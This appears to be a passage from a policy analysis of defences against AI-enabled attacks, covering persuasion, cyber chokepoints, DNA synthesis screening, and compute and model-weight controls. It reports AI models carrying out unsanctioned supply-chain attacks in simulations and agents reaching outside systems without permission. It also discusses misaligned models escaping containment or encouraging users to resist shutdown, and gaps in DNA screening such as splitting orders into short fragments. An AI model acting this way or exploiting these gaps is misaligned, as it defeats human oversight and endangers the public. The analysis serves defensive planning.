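An AI may also have little choice of route. A model that writes code inside a company may have access to the company's servers but no contact with politicians, while a model that advises politicians may have no access to servers. Each would use the route it had, even if another were easier. Nikoofal and Gümüs model terrorists who choose their target regardless of the defences. They cite as evidence that New York and Boston, which figured in the September 11 attacks, were among the cities that received the most security funding. This evidence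 is weak because the funding figures cover 2000 to 2008, so they mostly reflect spending after the attacks.

A defender who is unsure whether the attacker can choose its route freely can mix the two rules. Powell analyses threats that are partly strategic and partly not, such as bioterrorism alongside natural outbreaks of disease. Suppose the defender in the example thinks there is a 50% chance that the attacker can choose freely, a 25% chance that it can only use persuasion, and a 25% chance that it can only attack through chokepoints. The best division then puts 6.3 units on persuasion, compared with 4.5 under the equal-gains rule and 7.2 under the levelling rule.

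The last assumption is that one defender controls the whole budget. In practice, banks, DNA companies, AI developers and governments each decide for themselves. Bier finds that separate defenders tend to spend too much in total, because some of what each one buys only diverts the attacker to somebody else. She notes that in computer security they can instead spend too little. A firm that stops a virus also protects other firms, so each has a reason to leave the work to others.

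A charity or government office therefore has to consider what others already spend. If companies had spent 6 units on chokepoints and a public funder had 4 more to spend, the funder would put all 4 into persuasion under either rule at the original rate of 0.1. At a rate of 0.01, the funder would put the money into chokepoints under the equal-gains rule. Under the levelling rule, it would still put the money into persuasion, where it would achieve very little.

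### When to pay for information

Because so much depends on unknown rates, measuring them before buying more defence may be worthwhile, but only if the results could change what the defender does. Suppose the rate for persuasion is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.01, and the attacker will see which route is easier. If the defender can buy only the two specialised defences, it gains almost nothing by learning the rate. The division that suits a rate of 0.1 also does nearly as well as possible at 0.01, because no division helps much at that rate.

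Learning the persuasion rate becomes valuable when the defender has a third option, such as a shared defence with a rate of 0.05. This defence is worth buying if the persuasion rate is 0.01 but not if it is 0.1. A defender who doesn't know the rate should level the routes and then rely on the shared defence, which leaves the attacker with a 0.130 probability of success. If the defender could learn the rate first, for free, it would choose correctly in both cases, and the attacker's average probability of success would fall to 0.114. A study that settled the question would therefore be worth up to about 2 of the defender's 10 units. Few real studies are that conclusive, and the result can't help the defender if it arrives after the attack.

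Nikoofal and Gümüs find a similar pattern in their model. Information about the attacker has no value if the defender's existing beliefs already lead to the right choice. Its value generally rises and then falls as the budget grows, because a defender with very little money can't misallocate much and one with plenty can protect every target. In their numerical comparison, learning whether the attacker responds to defences was generally worth more than learning which target an unresponsive attacker prefers.

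For AI, that would mean testing whether a model blocked on one route tries another, and running trials of defences against persuasion. A developer could give a model a task in a sealed test environment, block the easiest forbidden shortcut, and see whether the model tries to persuade a simulated employee instead. If it did, the developer would have some reason to use the levelling rule. If it didn't, the result would be harder to interpret, because the model might have lacked the skill to switch or recognised the test.

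## Chokepoints against cyberattacks and biological weapons

The worked example used a single rate of return for defence at chokepoints, five times that of defence against persuasion, but real chokepoints vary a great deal. In computer security, many companies can each block some attacks, but none can block them all. Biology has something closer to a single chokepoint in the companies that make synthetic DNA, although nearly all the companies in one test shipped an order they should have stopped.

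### What AI attackers can do

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests how well AI models can break into computers. In 2024, the best models could barely complete beginners' tasks. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that Anthropic's model Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level tasks. No model could complete any of these tasks before April 2025.

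Each of these tasks tests one skill, but a real attack can involve dozens of steps. AISI therefore built "The Last Ones", a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to capture and would, by its estimate, take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, in 3 of 10 attempts. By May, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, a newer version of the model had finished in 6 of 10. It was also the first to complete a second simulated network, in 3 of 10 attempts.

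AISI measures progress by how long a human expert would need for the tasks that models complete 80% of the time. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 have since exceeded that trend. The figures are least certain for the newest models, because AISI has only six tasks of eight hours or more and these models solve nearly all of them.

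The simulated networks are easier targets than many real ones. Nobody defends them, the model is not penalised for setting off alarms, and the testers give it access to the network at the start. AISI could not say whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended system. The results are most worrying for organisations that neglect basic security.

### Hardening software and networks

*Hardening* means making software and networks harder to break into. The most thorough method is to remove a whole class of flaw. For example, many serious attacks exploit programs that read or write outside the memory they are supposed to use. Programmers using older languages such as C have to avoid this mistake themselves, whereas newer languages such as Rust reject most code that could contain it. Rewriting a program in Rust therefore removes most of its memory flaws, including those nobody has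 found. But rewriting a large system can take years, and it doesn't stop attackers from logging in with stolen passwords.

*Patching* repairs flaws one at a time. The vendor writes the repair, but on many systems each customer has to install it. A hospital may wait because a restart would interrupt its work, or because the update might break old equipment. Meanwhile, attackers can compare the patched software with the old version to find the flaw. *Artificial Intelligence, Cyber, and Global Risk* (2026), from the Federation of American Scientists, summarises a July 2025 meeting of about fifty experts, who broadly agreed that criminals and state attackers still relied mainly on phishing, stolen passwords and known flaws, because those methods work.

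AI makes slow patching more dangerous because it can quickly turn a known flaw into a working attack. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by AISI and its American counterpart, used a test based on 41 known flaws in part of Google's Chrome browser. On average, the strongest models ran code of their choosing on the target in 20 of the 41 cases. AI can also help with repairs, and AISI has used it to find and fix faulty settings in its own cloud systems, but a patch protects only the machines that have it installed.

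The next two steps limit what an attacker can do after getting in. Limiting access means giving each employee and program only the permissions they need, and requiring more than a password. Dividing a network means separating its parts, so that someone who takes over a receptionist's computer cannot reach the payroll from it. Both give the defender more chances to stop a long attack. If the steps are independent and the attacker cannot retry, an attacker with a 98% chance of completing each of 32 steps succeeds about 52% of the time. Cutting the chance at each step to 95% cuts overall success to 19%.

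Developers can also restrict who may use their strongest models. For example, OpenAI released GPT-5.4-Cyber only to vetted experts, according to Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute*. But open-weight models soon catch up. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that two leading open models performed about as well as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. In 2025, the gap was six to ten months.

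An attacker can also afford to run an open model many times. AISI put the price of a full attempt on one of its simulated networks at about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model, and $46 with GLM-5.2, an open one. GLM-5.2 got only about a third of the way through "The Last Ones" on average. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, finished it in 1 of 10 attempts. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that Moonshot later released the model's weights.

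Restricting users does not stop a misaligned model from attacking on its own initiative. In September 2026, AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than the company's earlier models did. These attacks reach victims through software or services the victims rely on.

| Measure | Can attackers get round it? | Who has to act? | Can it tell attacks from ordinary use? |
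|---|---|---|---|
| Removing classes of flaw | Yes, through other flaws or stolen passwords | The makers of each program | It does not need to |
| Patching | Yes, through flaws nobody has reported | One vendor, then often every customer | It does not need to |
| Limiting access | Sometimes, by deceiving someone who has access | Every organisation | Poorly, if the attacker uses an employee's account |
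| Dividing networks | With difficulty, if the divisions hold | Every organisation | In part, because unusual traffic between divisions stands out |
| Restricting strong models | Yes, with an open model some months later | A few developers | Poorly, because attackers and defenders ask for similar help |

Removing flaws has the advantage over other kinds of guarding that nobody has to decide who is dangerous, because honest users don't need the flaws. But no measure in the table covers every way in. A bank has to protect its email, its old servers, its suppliers' software and its employees' passwords, while an attacker may need to breach only one of them.

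The experts at the Federation's meeting said firms persistently underinvest in hardening partly because the benefits spill over to other firms, and partly because it is unclear who is liable when something goes wrong. The share of attacks each measure stops is hard to establish because organisations seldom report, or even notice, failed attempts.

### How DNA companies screen orders

Many pathogens' genetic sequences are freely available online, but an attacker also needs physical DNA. *Synthesis screening* means checking orders for synthetic DNA or RNA, and the customers who place them, for signs of danger. *Strengthening global biosecurity for synthetic nucleic acid technology* describes the usual checks. Software compares the ordered sequence, and the proteins it would produce, with databases of known pathogens and toxins. The supplier also checks who the customer is, whether their institution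 is legitimate and whether their stated purpose is plausible.

Gammack, who works for a DNA company, explains in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that if the software flags an order, staff look into the customer, the institution and the intended use before deciding whether to make the DNA. Many alarms are false. *Red-teaming as an imperative for strengthening synthetic nucleic acid screening* cites a study of a standard comparison tool in which an average of 34% of results wrongly pointed to a dangerous pathogen or toxin.

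*How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), published by the American think tank IFP, calls synthetic DNA the best available chokepoint against biological attack. Staff at Sentinel Bio, which funds screening projects, wrote the paper, so they have an interest in its conclusion. With research partners, they compared more than 200 other places to intervene, from pipettes to safety cabinets, and found none as promising.

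Synthetic DNA comes close to meeting all three conditions for a chokepoint. Almost every way of engineering a pathogen that could cause a pandemic requires it, though people who already have a live pathogen can manage with less of it. Only about 200 companies make gene-length DNA, and about 70% of them are in the United States, China and the European Union. An order for DNA also reveals far more about the buyer's purpose than an order for petri dishes.

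### AI-designed proteins

Most screening software checks for resemblance to known threats, and AI can alter a threat to reduce that resemblance. Jake Beal, whose team makes one such program, tested it on 10,000 AI-altered versions of a toxin, and it caught almost none of them (The Tech, 2025).

Beal and others then studied the problem across several screening programs. Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025) used publicly available AI tools to redesign dangerous proteins in *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*. They produced about 76,000 designs from 72 proteins, entirely on computers, according to Science News' *AI-designed proteins test biosecurity safeguards*. The programs recognised nearly all the original proteins but missed many of the redesigned ones.

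The developers then repaired their programs. *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*, the study's preprint, reports that the repaired programs detected an average of 97% of the designs judged more likely to work like the originals. A design that escapes detection may not work, so the remaining 3% is not an attacker's chance of success. Later laboratory tests with harmless proteins suggested that the design tools might not be able to change a protein enough to evade the repaired programs while keeping it working.

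In *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues (2026) gave four repaired screening programs a harder test, using fragments of the redesigned sequences. Two did well without further changes. The third missed too many dangerous fragments and the fourth raised too many false alarms, but newer versions of both did better. They warn that sequence-based screening will fail if AI learns to design working proteins that barely resemble natural ones. Software would then have to predict what a sequence does, and as of July 2026 no such system was ready for routine use.

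### Companies that do not screen well enough

Better screening software helps only if companies use it and act on its warnings. *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* describes a test in which a fictitious organisation with no laboratory ordered DNA from 38 companies. Of these, 36 shipped fragments that together could have been used to rebuild the 1918 influenza virus. The 36 companies included 12 of the 13 members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose members screen orders voluntarily. IFP says the study's methods were hotly debated, but that unpublished tests, including one its authors worked on, also found screening inadequate.

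Companies outside the consortium are therefore only part of the gap in screening. By a common estimate, its members hold about 80% of the world market. But an attacker needs only one seller that screens poorly, so the share of companies that screen well is a better guide to safety than their share of sales.

IFP replies that attackers often cannot tell which companies fail to screen. It modelled an attacker who may give up before ordering, may happen to choose a company that does not screen, and may try again after a refusal. In the model, raising the share of companies that screen from 10% to 20% added almost no protection, but protection improved quickly above 50 to 60%. IFP set a target of more than 80%.

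They compare screening to LoJack, a hidden radio transmitter that helps police find stolen cars. Car theft fell sharply in cities that introduced LoJack, though fewer than 2% of cars had it, because thieves could not tell which cars to avoid. But a stolen car with LoJack leads police to the thief, while an attacker whose DNA order is refused learns which company to avoid next time.

The comparison works only if a refusal has consequences for the attacker. Suppose 80% of companies screen orders and catch 90% of the dangerous ones. An attacker who picks a company at random will fail 72% of the time, but can keep trying until an order gets through. If half of all failures lead to an arrest or make the attacker give up, the chance of eventual success falls to 44%. If all of them do, it falls to 28%. Reporting suspicious customers to the police may therefore do as much good as improving the screening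 software.

### The law and the remaining gaps

American rules on screening have become less certain. The government issued voluntary guidance in 2010 and later made screening a funding requirement, according to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026). Under a framework issued in 2024, scientists with federal life-science grants could buy synthetic DNA only from companies that screened. This gave companies a commercial reason to screen but did not restrict sales to other customers.

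The order behind that framework was rescinded in January 2025, according to the Center for Health Security's *For Providers & Benchtop Manufacturers*. In May 2025, another order required agencies to revise or replace the framework. In September 2026, the government web page *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* still said that a new version was to come. The official standard was due to change on 13 October. Under the new standard, according to Ram (2026) in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook*, companies would have to catch sequences that are dangerous because of what they do, even if they resemble nothing on a government list. Wittmann and colleagues had found no software ready to do this routinely, and by 2 October the promised guidance had not appeared.

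A bill introduced in the Senate in January 2026 would make all American gene synthesis companies screen orders and customers, according to the National Law Review's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (2026). In July, Gammack was still urging Congress to act. The British government has named mandatory screening a priority, and the EU's proposed Biotech Act would require it. When IFP reviewed these plans in June 2026, none had become a working mandate.

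Rules for suppliers also miss DNA that laboratories make themselves with a *benchtop synthesiser*, a machine that produces DNA on demand, because no outside company sees an order. According to the Center for Health Security, manufacturers should build screening into these machines under the 2024 American framework. IFP reports that few are in use so far, but that they can make increasingly long sequences and nobody works full-time on securing them. Building in checks now would be far easier than adding them to thousands of machines later.

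Short pieces of DNA are another gap. Up to five times as many companies make them as make gene-length DNA, and a short piece reveals less about the buyer's purpose.

### What screening costs

Comparing sequences is cheap, and some of the software is free, but checking customers costs more. IFP cites a study in which human review cost $14.04 per customer, while AI-assisted checks cost $1.18 and were at least as accurate. A typical gene-length order costs $70 to $210. For a new customer placing one such order, human review would cost about 7–20% of the order's price, and an AI-assisted check less than 2%. While screening is voluntary, even a small cost can discourage companies from doing it, because a competitor that skips the checks may win the order.

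IFP also cites analyses by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience and RAND Europe, which found that mandatory screening in Britain would bring £3.50 in benefits for every £1 spent, a net gain of £150 million a year over 20 years. Any such estimate depends heavily on how likely an attack is, which is hard to judge from so few known attempts. IFP knows of no case in which anyone has used synthetic DNA to build a biological weapon. James Diggans of the DNA company Twist Bioscience told Science News that "close to zero" people have tried to produce malicious proteins. There are also too few known attempts to estimate what share of attacks screening would stop.

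### Whether guarding chokepoints only moves the danger

Metal detectors at airports drove some terrorists from hijacking to kidnapping, and chokepoints against AI attacks could have a similar effect. Several experts at the Federation of American Scientists' meeting expected this in computer security. They thought that as AI helps defenders repair flaws faster, attackers may turn to deceiving people, and defenders are weaker against persuasion. In biology, someone whom DNA companies refuse to supply might look for a live pathogen instead.

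Even so, a chokepoint can give defenders time. Open models trail closed ones by four to seven months, which is enough time to patch a browser on millions of computers but not to replace a hospital's old systems. The delay would have to be longer in biology, because IFP wants to use it to develop and distribute vaccines and protective equipment, which takes years. Even in the fastest global vaccine rollout ever, low-income countries waited more than two years for adequate supplies of COVID-19 vaccine.

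There may still be some time to gain. In a trial that IFP's authors helped to fund, 153 novices spent eight weeks on laboratory tasks relevant to making a virus. AI models from mid-2025 did not help much with the full set of tasks, though novices who had them did better on 16 of 17 individual tasks. Models have improved since, so the trial is weak evidence of how long this margin will last.

Attacks that pass through chokepoints also leave evidence there. A DNA company that keeps records can tell investigators who placed an order and where it went, and companies that share records can notice when a customer refused by one company tries another. Computer logs can show which account an intruder used. Even if a misaligned AI hired someone to order the DNA, the record would lead to that person, who might know where the money came from.

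## Compute and model-weight controls as defences on every route

Every AI attack needs a trained model and chips to run it on, so a defender who controlled both could weaken attacks on all routes at once, whereas screening DNA orders or patching browsers defends only one. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes that governments keep AI from terrorists much as they do nuclear weapons. Governments would track advanced chips as they track fissile material (the uranium or plutonium for a bomb) and guard model weights like other dangerous secrets.

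Compute and model-weight controls work less well against attackers who already have access to a model and the chips to run it. A misaligned model already runs on its developer's chips, and anyone with a chatbot account can use the company's model and chips.

### Why chips are easier to control than software

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) gives four reasons why compute control is practical. Large AI data centres are hard to hide because they hold thousands of specialised chips and use a lot of electricity. Whoever holds a chip can shut other people out, if necessary by unplugging it. Inspectors can count chips and measure their speed. Very few companies can make the most advanced chips. TSMC, in Taiwan, manufactures most of them using machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds, and Nvidia had more than 90% of the market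 for designing data-centre AI chips. Algorithms and model weights have none of these advantages once they are public, since anyone can copy them at almost no cost.

Controls on AI chips can also leave ordinary computing unaffected. By the paper's estimate, fewer than one in 400,000 of the chips made in 2022 were high-end AI chips for data centres.

Controlling who trains a leading model is much easier than controlling who runs one, because training takes thousands of chips and running a single copy takes very few. Sastry and colleagues therefore expect compute controls to work poorly against small deployments, especially when the weights are already public.

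### Export rules, location checks and reporting

The main controls on chips in force in late 2026 are American export rules. Until November, sellers needed a licence to send advanced AI chips to about 40 countries, or to companies based in China and certain other countries, wherever those companies operated. Chinese companies could still rent chips. According to the Associated Press's *Trump Administration Moves to Block China from Indirect Access* (2026), Megaspeed, a Singapore company, rents computing power in Southeast Asian data centres to Chinese companies and is suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China.

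On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department issued a rule to close this gap. Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) explains that sellers now need a licence if they know chips are going to a data centre that will give companies from the restricted countries more than a set amount of computing power. If the data centre won't disclose enough about its customers, the rule presumes the seller knows. The rule also adds Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil to the countries for which sellers need licences, with an exception for American companies that meet reporting requirements.

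The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites an estimate that the threshold equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips. Figures in Sastry and colleagues' paper, including an assumed speed for the H100, imply that 750 H100s would need nearly three years to train GPT-4, a leading model of 2023, but at most about five days to train AlphaFold 2, a specialised model that predicts protein shapes. Better algorithms shorten both times every year.

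The rule exempts computing for "commercial recommender systems", the software that chooses what people see on shopping sites and social media. The exemption makes sense if the aim is to slow the training of Chinese AI models, but as a defence against persuasion, the rule leaves out the software that decides which messages reach a large audience.

Licences are of little use if smugglers can move the chips after delivery. The Chip Security Act, a bill before Congress, would require a way of checking where exported chips are. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists the options as inspections, statements by companies, and signals from the chips. In one design that uses signals, a server in a known place sends the chip a request and times the reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, a chip that replies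 within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,500 kilometres of the server. A slow reply does not establish where the chip is. The chip also needs a secret key so that no other machine can reply in its place.

The industry's trade association called such tracking "potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Bill Foster, a congressman who supports the bill, said in November that Nvidia's representatives had told him privately, but never in writing, that they could do it. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports that Nvidia then announced that foreign companies renting out its chips would have to use its location-tracking software. Congressional leaders had agreed in early December to put the bill into the annual defence package, but Congress had not yet passed it.

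The bill may be weak even if it passes. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that the version a House committee approved in March would let the Commerce Department choose "periodic" inspections, which would give smugglers time to move chips back before the inspectors arrived. It would also give the department a year to impose any requirement. Rehman has no legal training, but both points follow from the wording of the bill. Hendrycks and colleagues also treat enforcing export rules and confirming that owners have scrapped their old chips as harder than adding location features to chips.

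Reporting rules are less developed. A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, required reporting on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained on biological sequences. Malaysia's trade minister said in November 2026 that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA. A draft US House bill, the FRONTIER Act, would set minimum federal safety standards for powerful models, according to *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (Kasanmascheff, 2026).

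The export rules mainly target China. They do little about an American company whose model is misaligned, because that company can buy as many chips as it can afford.

### Five levels of security for model weights

The research organisation RAND (2024) interviewed 32 experts and defined five levels of security for model weights. Each level includes everything required at the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Some of what it adds |
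|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Access logs, and more than a password to log in |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights kept only on servers, and security reviews by outsiders |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and disloyal employees | Software that lets staff use the weights without copying them |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Isolated storage, and hardware limits on how fast data can leave |
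| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights kept off all outside networks except when serving users |

Limiting how fast data can leave a system helps protect the weights of leading models because those weights take up terabytes. At 10 kilobytes a second, a thief would need more than three years to extract one terabyte. But a company with millions of users sends out text much faster than that, so a strict limit could interrupt the service. RAND's experts disagreed sharply about whether such limits help and how much they would hurt legitimate use.

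RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet reach SL5. In the talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025), co-leader of a task force on SL5, hoped to make that possible within three years. A first version of a standard for SL5 data centres, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, appeared in 2026, but companies would still have to build the data centres.

Thiergart said companies did not publicly disclose which level they had reached. In May 2025, she informally estimated that most leading developers were finishing SL2 and moving to SL3, that a few might be starting on SL4, and that some were well behind. Two months later, experts at the Federation of American Scientists' meeting said security at many AI companies was closer to that of a university or start-up than of an organisation guarding national secrets. Both assessments are more than a year old, and neither is based on an inspection.

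SL2 does not cover insider threats, which RAND considers one of the biggest risks for a company at that level. An attacker could bribe or persuade an employee to copy the weights, so securing the weights depends partly on defending against persuasion. One remedy is to give fewer people access to the weights. Some of RAND's experts wanted to limit access to a few dozen people at most, while others thought such a deep cut unnecessary or impractical.

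Even perfect security for the weights would not protect the know-how behind them. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) warns that a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen can give away some of the methods for building better models.

### Which attackers the controls reach

Weight security and compute control stop different attackers, and each has large gaps:

| How the attacker gets a model | Does weight security help? | Does compute control help? |
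|---|---|---|
| Steals a closed model | Yes | Only if the thief needs many chips |
| Trains a new model | No | Yes, if training takes a large cluster of chips |
| Downloads an open model | No | Only against use on a large scale |
| Uses a company's product | No | No, because the company supplies the chips |
| Is a misaligned model inside a company | Yes, if it stops the model copying itself out | Yes, if it denies an escaped copy enough chips |

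AI agents from more than one developer reached outside systems without permission in 2026, so companies have good reason to prepare for a model that tries to escape. Thiergart recommends treating AI systems as a new kind of insider threat. She does not believe any security system could indefinitely contain an AI far more capable than people, but she thinks one could delay its escape.

The controls fit the cyber route best. The models best at hacking have been large general ones, which take a lot of computing power to train and which their developers have reason to keep secret. But attacking with a trained model is cheap. A full attempt on one of the AI Security Institute's simulated networks costs $46, so a thousand attempts would cost about $46,000. Compute controls might therefore prevent a very large campaign, but not an individual break-in.

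How well these controls prevent AI-assisted weapons attacks depends on what help the attacker needs. A novice who wants guidance through laboratory work may need a leading general model. A trained biologist might get more from a small specialised model, and the computing limits that hold back general models do little to restrict small ones. Sastry and colleagues warn that compute controls could be ineffective if such small models proved dangerous. Securing model weights would not help once a developer had published them. Sastry and colleagues cite researchers who removed the safeguards from Meta's Llama 2 Chat, an open model, for $200 using one chip.

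Compute and model-weight controls protect least against persuasion. The open model that matched GPT-4o in political persuasion has 8 billion parameters. At two bytes each, they take up about 16 gigabytes, which fits on a powerful gaming computer. Sastry and colleagues recommend leaving consumer hardware out of compute controls, to protect privacy and because only large-scale computing is easy to tell apart from ordinary use.

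A persuader also does not need to steal a popular model whose users already talk to it every day. RAND's analysis of weight security excluded misuse through a company's normal service, which securing the weights cannot prevent. Limiting outgoing data to 10 kilobytes a second would make stealing a terabyte of weights take years, but a 294-word argument would still get through in about a fifth of a second.

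Computing power may still matter for some kinds of persuasion. Talking to millions of people at once takes many chips, although far fewer than training a leading model. Gaining a ministry's trust through two years of good advice may also require a much more capable model than winning a ten-minute argument about taxes. The persuasion experiments tested only short conversations, so they don't show whether it does.

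### How long a secret model stays ahead

Weight security protects the public from a dangerous ability only until someone publishes a model that has it. RAND sees no value in guarding copies of a model after that. In the AI Security Institute's cyber tests, open models now catch up with closed ones within four to seven months.

Chip controls could lengthen the delay. Chinese companies publish some of the strongest open models, and American rules restrict the chips they can use. Sastry and colleagues argue that training a model of a given ability gets cheaper every year, but the best models keep needing more computing power, so those who control the most chips should stay ahead.

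There is little sign of this so far in the cyber tests, where the gap has shrunk since 2025 even though export controls were in force throughout. The gap might have shrunk faster without them, or smuggled and rented chips might have weakened their effect. But a defender should plan for a delay of months.

The American government's November rule repealed the previous administration's AI Diffusion Rule, including its restrictions on exporting model weights. This changed little in practice, because the government had never enforced the Diffusion Rule.

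### Preventing access and switching a model off

Weight security and chip licences prevent attackers from getting a model. A switch that turns a model off can limit the damage afterwards, but only if someone notices the harm, can reach the computers and is willing to act. A developer can stop a model on its own servers but not a stolen copy on somebody else's, though a cloud company could cut off a copy that it recognised. Sastry and colleagues describe chips that an authority could disable remotely and training runs that several parties would have to approve, but they present many of their mechanisms as sketches.

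The ability to switch off a model is most useful when the harm is obvious and still going on. If an AI is spreading through a company's network, switching it off at least prevents further theft. On the weapons route, switching off the model can cut off further advice but can't recover a pathogen that someone has already made.

With persuasion, the people who would have to notice and act may be the ones the model has persuaded. Officials who trust an AI adviser more than their own staff are unlikely to ask for its removal, and switching it off would not return any authority they had already given away. Users attached to a popular model could also resist its withdrawal, and the company might lose sales. A misaligned model could encourage that resistance in its conversations with users.

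A defender could reduce this problem by settling the rules in advance. For example, a company could give an outside body the power to suspend a model when tests show certain behaviour, without needing its users' agreement. That would take the decision away from the people most exposed to the model, but the outside body would then become a target for persuasion.

### The case for funding these controls first

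The theft of model weights is permanent, which is a good reason to pay for security early. RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. High security also takes years to build, so a government that waits for a clear threat may start too late. The work falls to a small number of AI developers, cloud companies and chip makers, so it is far easier to organise than teaching a whole population to resist persuasion.

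Companies already have a commercial reason to protect models that cost tens or hundreds of millions of dollars to train. They have much less reason to pay for SL4 or SL5, which would slow their researchers down while much of the benefit went to the public. Public money would therefore add most at those levels. IFP has proposed a national effort to reach SL5, and Thiergart suggests rewarding secure companies with cheaper electricity or exemptions from building regulations.

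The case for spending a safety budget on chip controls is weaker. They cost American companies sales, and governments already pursue them because of national rivalry. Extra safety money would do more good spent on checking where chips go and who rents them than on lobbying for another export ban.

The main objection to relying on compute or model-weight controls is that they do little about persuasion. Under the test for a shared defence, a measure that barely affects persuasion has to compete with ordinary chokepoint defences on how well it protects chokepoints. Weight security may well pass that test on the cyber route alone, but its cost should not count as spending against persuasion.

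The controls could also make persuasion by AI companies or their models more dangerous. If only a few companies had the best models and enough chips to serve everyone, their managers, or the models themselves, would have more influence over what people hear. Sastry and colleagues list concentration of power among the main risks of compute control. Independent audits of the models could reduce this risk, but they would have to check what the models say to users as well as whether their weights are secure.

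Sastry and colleagues expect advances in hardware and algorithms to gradually weaken these controls, and suggest using the delay to develop other defences. The delay is less useful against persuasion, because there is no equivalent of a software patch to prepare.

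## Whether guarding physical action makes persuasion defences unnecessary

Since compute and model-weight controls do little against persuasion itself, a defender might try to stop whatever persuaded people go on to do. If that worked, it would be unnecessary to protect people's beliefs. The argument has four steps:

1. Persuaded people matter only through what they do.
2. Catastrophic acts, such as building a pathogen, pass through points that somebody guards.
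3. The guards judge the act and not the belief behind it. A DNA company refuses a dangerous order whether the customer is a terrorist or an AI's sincere recruit.
4. It is therefore enough to strengthen the guards.

Guarding physical action makes persuasion defences unnecessary against many attacks. If an attack has to succeed by persuasion and then at a chokepoint, a defender should block whichever step is cheaper to block, which is usually the chokepoint. If this were true of every attack, defenders would save a lot of money, and nobody would have to decide which messages count as manipulation.

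### Power that changes hands lawfully

Persuaded people matter only through what they do or fail to do. An operator who trusts an AI may not switch it off, and a persuaded parliament may never pass a safety law. A guard can't catch these omissions because there is no order or login to inspect.

The claim that catastrophic acts pass through guarded points is much weaker, because votes, appointments, budgets and repeals can transfer power without passing through one. Officials who cancel a safety check on their AI adviser's successor, or give the adviser authority over the power grid, may have the legal right to do so, in which case a guard who stopped them would be breaking the law. Courts and auditors review official decisions, but they mostly check whether the official had the authority and followed the procedure.

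Voters can also decide physical controls on AI directly. On 3 November 2026, voters in ten American states decided 41 local ballot measures on data centres, according to Frances (2026), in *Crypto Bubble Check*. A "yes" vote on 28 of them would limit construction through bans or moratoriums. An AI company, or its model, would have an interest in such votes, and either result would be lawful.

Some dangerous physical acts also bypass the guards. The newest American DNA screening policy covers only sequences of 50 base pairs or more. In *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), the biologist Kevin Esvelt warns that someone could order many shorter pieces from different companies and join them. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins adds that people can alter DNA in many ways without synthesising it from scratch. Spending more on guards can at least narrow these gaps, but it would do nothing about a lawful vote.

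### Guards and the people above them

Checks on physical actions often assess the person as well as the act. Guidance from ASPR, the US health department's preparedness office, calls for verifying that each recipient of a dangerous genetic sequence is legitimate. A scientist with a real post and a plausible project may well pass. An AI that could choose its recruits would therefore look for people likely to pass these checks.

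A persuader can also target a guard's superiors. If a reviewer at a DNA company refuses an order, the customer may call a manager and convince them to approve it. Software can remove some of these opportunities. Under the new American policy, a benchtop synthesiser must refuse any job that approved screening software has not authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use. Persuasion doesn't work on the machine, but people still decide what the software treats as dangerous. The policy gives that decision to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a government agency, so a persuader who influenced its list could affect every machine at once.

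### A laboratory worker and a legislature

The White House issued a new DNA screening policy on 5 November 2026 to replace its 2024 framework. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains the rules, which take full effect in October 2027. Anyone who receives federal money for life-science research will have to buy synthetic DNA from certified suppliers, which must screen orders, check customers, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years.

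Suppose an AI befriends a technician at a federally funded laboratory and, after a year of daily conversation, persuades her to order part of a dangerous virus. She believes she is helping to develop a vaccine. If the screening works as intended, the software flags the sequence regardless of her motives, the supplier holds the order, the FBI receives a report, and the records lead investigators to the technician. The AI would then fail to obtain the material even though it had completely persuaded her.

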